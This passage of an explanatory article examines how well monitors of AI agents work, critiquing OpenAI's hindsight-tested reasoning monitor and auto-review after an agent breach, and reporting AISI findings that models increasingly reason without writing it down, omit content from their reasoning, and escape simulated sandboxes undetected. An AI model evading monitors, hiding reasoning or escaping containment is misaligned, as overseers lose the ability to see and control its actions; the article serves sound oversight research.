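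Encouragingly, OpenAI estimates that its current reasoning monitor would have given more than a day's warning of the breach. The company has also tried "auto-review", in which a second model examines any action that needs special permission, then blocks it or asks the user to confirm. In preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. An attack depends on a chain of actions, so stopping most of them might well stop the attack.

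But both tests used an incident whose outcome everyone knew, which makes a monitor look better than it would on a new incident, because its designers know what they need to catch. OpenAI acknowledges that hindsight helped it improve detection of the kinds of behaviour involved in the incident when it retrospectively reviewed training and test runs. It doesn't say how far the same lessons shaped the monitor it now uses.

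This advantage can be large. Suppose a team writes ten versions of a monitor, and each has an independent 30% chance of catching any particular incident. There is a 97% chance that at least one version catches the incident that has already happened. The team adopts that version and reports that it works, but its chance of catching the next, unrelated incident is still 30%.

Tests on an attack also leave out the ordinary runs that a monitor has to ignore. A monitor that flagged every action would catch the whole attack, and neither of OpenAI's results comes with a false-flag rate. Replaying old records also can't show how the attack would have changed if the monitor had blocked actions. These agents rarely gave up, so they would probably have tried something else, and the replay can't show whether the monitor would have caught it. Even when a monitor raises an alert, someone has to act on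 it, and the warning of 27 June failed at that step.

A fairer test would settle the monitor's design in advance, then run it on new incidents mixed with a large amount of normal work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, did part of this with a monitor for cheating. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and measured it against cases of cheating that people had identified by hand. It treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds, which is sensible because those cases can't include cheating that people failed to recognise.

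monika_j and Hobbhahn want independent evaluators to test monitors from inside the companies that use them. Among other things, the evaluators would ask whether monitors cover every internal use of agents, whether they would detect an agent operating outside its developer's control, and whether the monitors themselves can be trusted. The question about coverage may be the most valuable, given the gap in OpenAI's own monitoring in July.

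### Models that are harder to monitor

A monitor that works well today may work less well on the next model. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how far people can tell, from the available evidence, what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. It adds that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), describes some as weakening "faster than we anticipated".

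The test details here come from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model managed only six-minute problems. A monitor that reads written reasoning can't check reasoning that the model doesn't need to write down. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI instructed them to do this, so the result doesn't show how often they would do it unprompted.

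AISI also told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. The test used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. Even so, the increase over earlier models is large for anyone relying on this kind of monitor.

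The companies that build these models expect the trend to continue. Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, reports OpenAI research showing that as models get better at predicting text, the basic skill they learn in training, they also get better at reasoning without writing anything down. Some changes in model design have the same effect. Further training by trial and error, and training on text that other models wrote, can give models more control over what they write in their reasoning. Measures of these two abilities are imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but together they suggest that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning.

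Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, has the same worry. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey says the worry makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

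None of this affects Maria's simplest check, because the payment company's books show the second payment whether or not the refund agent wrote down a reason for it. Checks against independent records should therefore become relatively more valuable as reasoning gets harder to read. But the books record a payment only after the money has left. To stop the first wrong payment, the shop would have to hold every refund until a program had compared it with the original order, and customers would wait a little longer.
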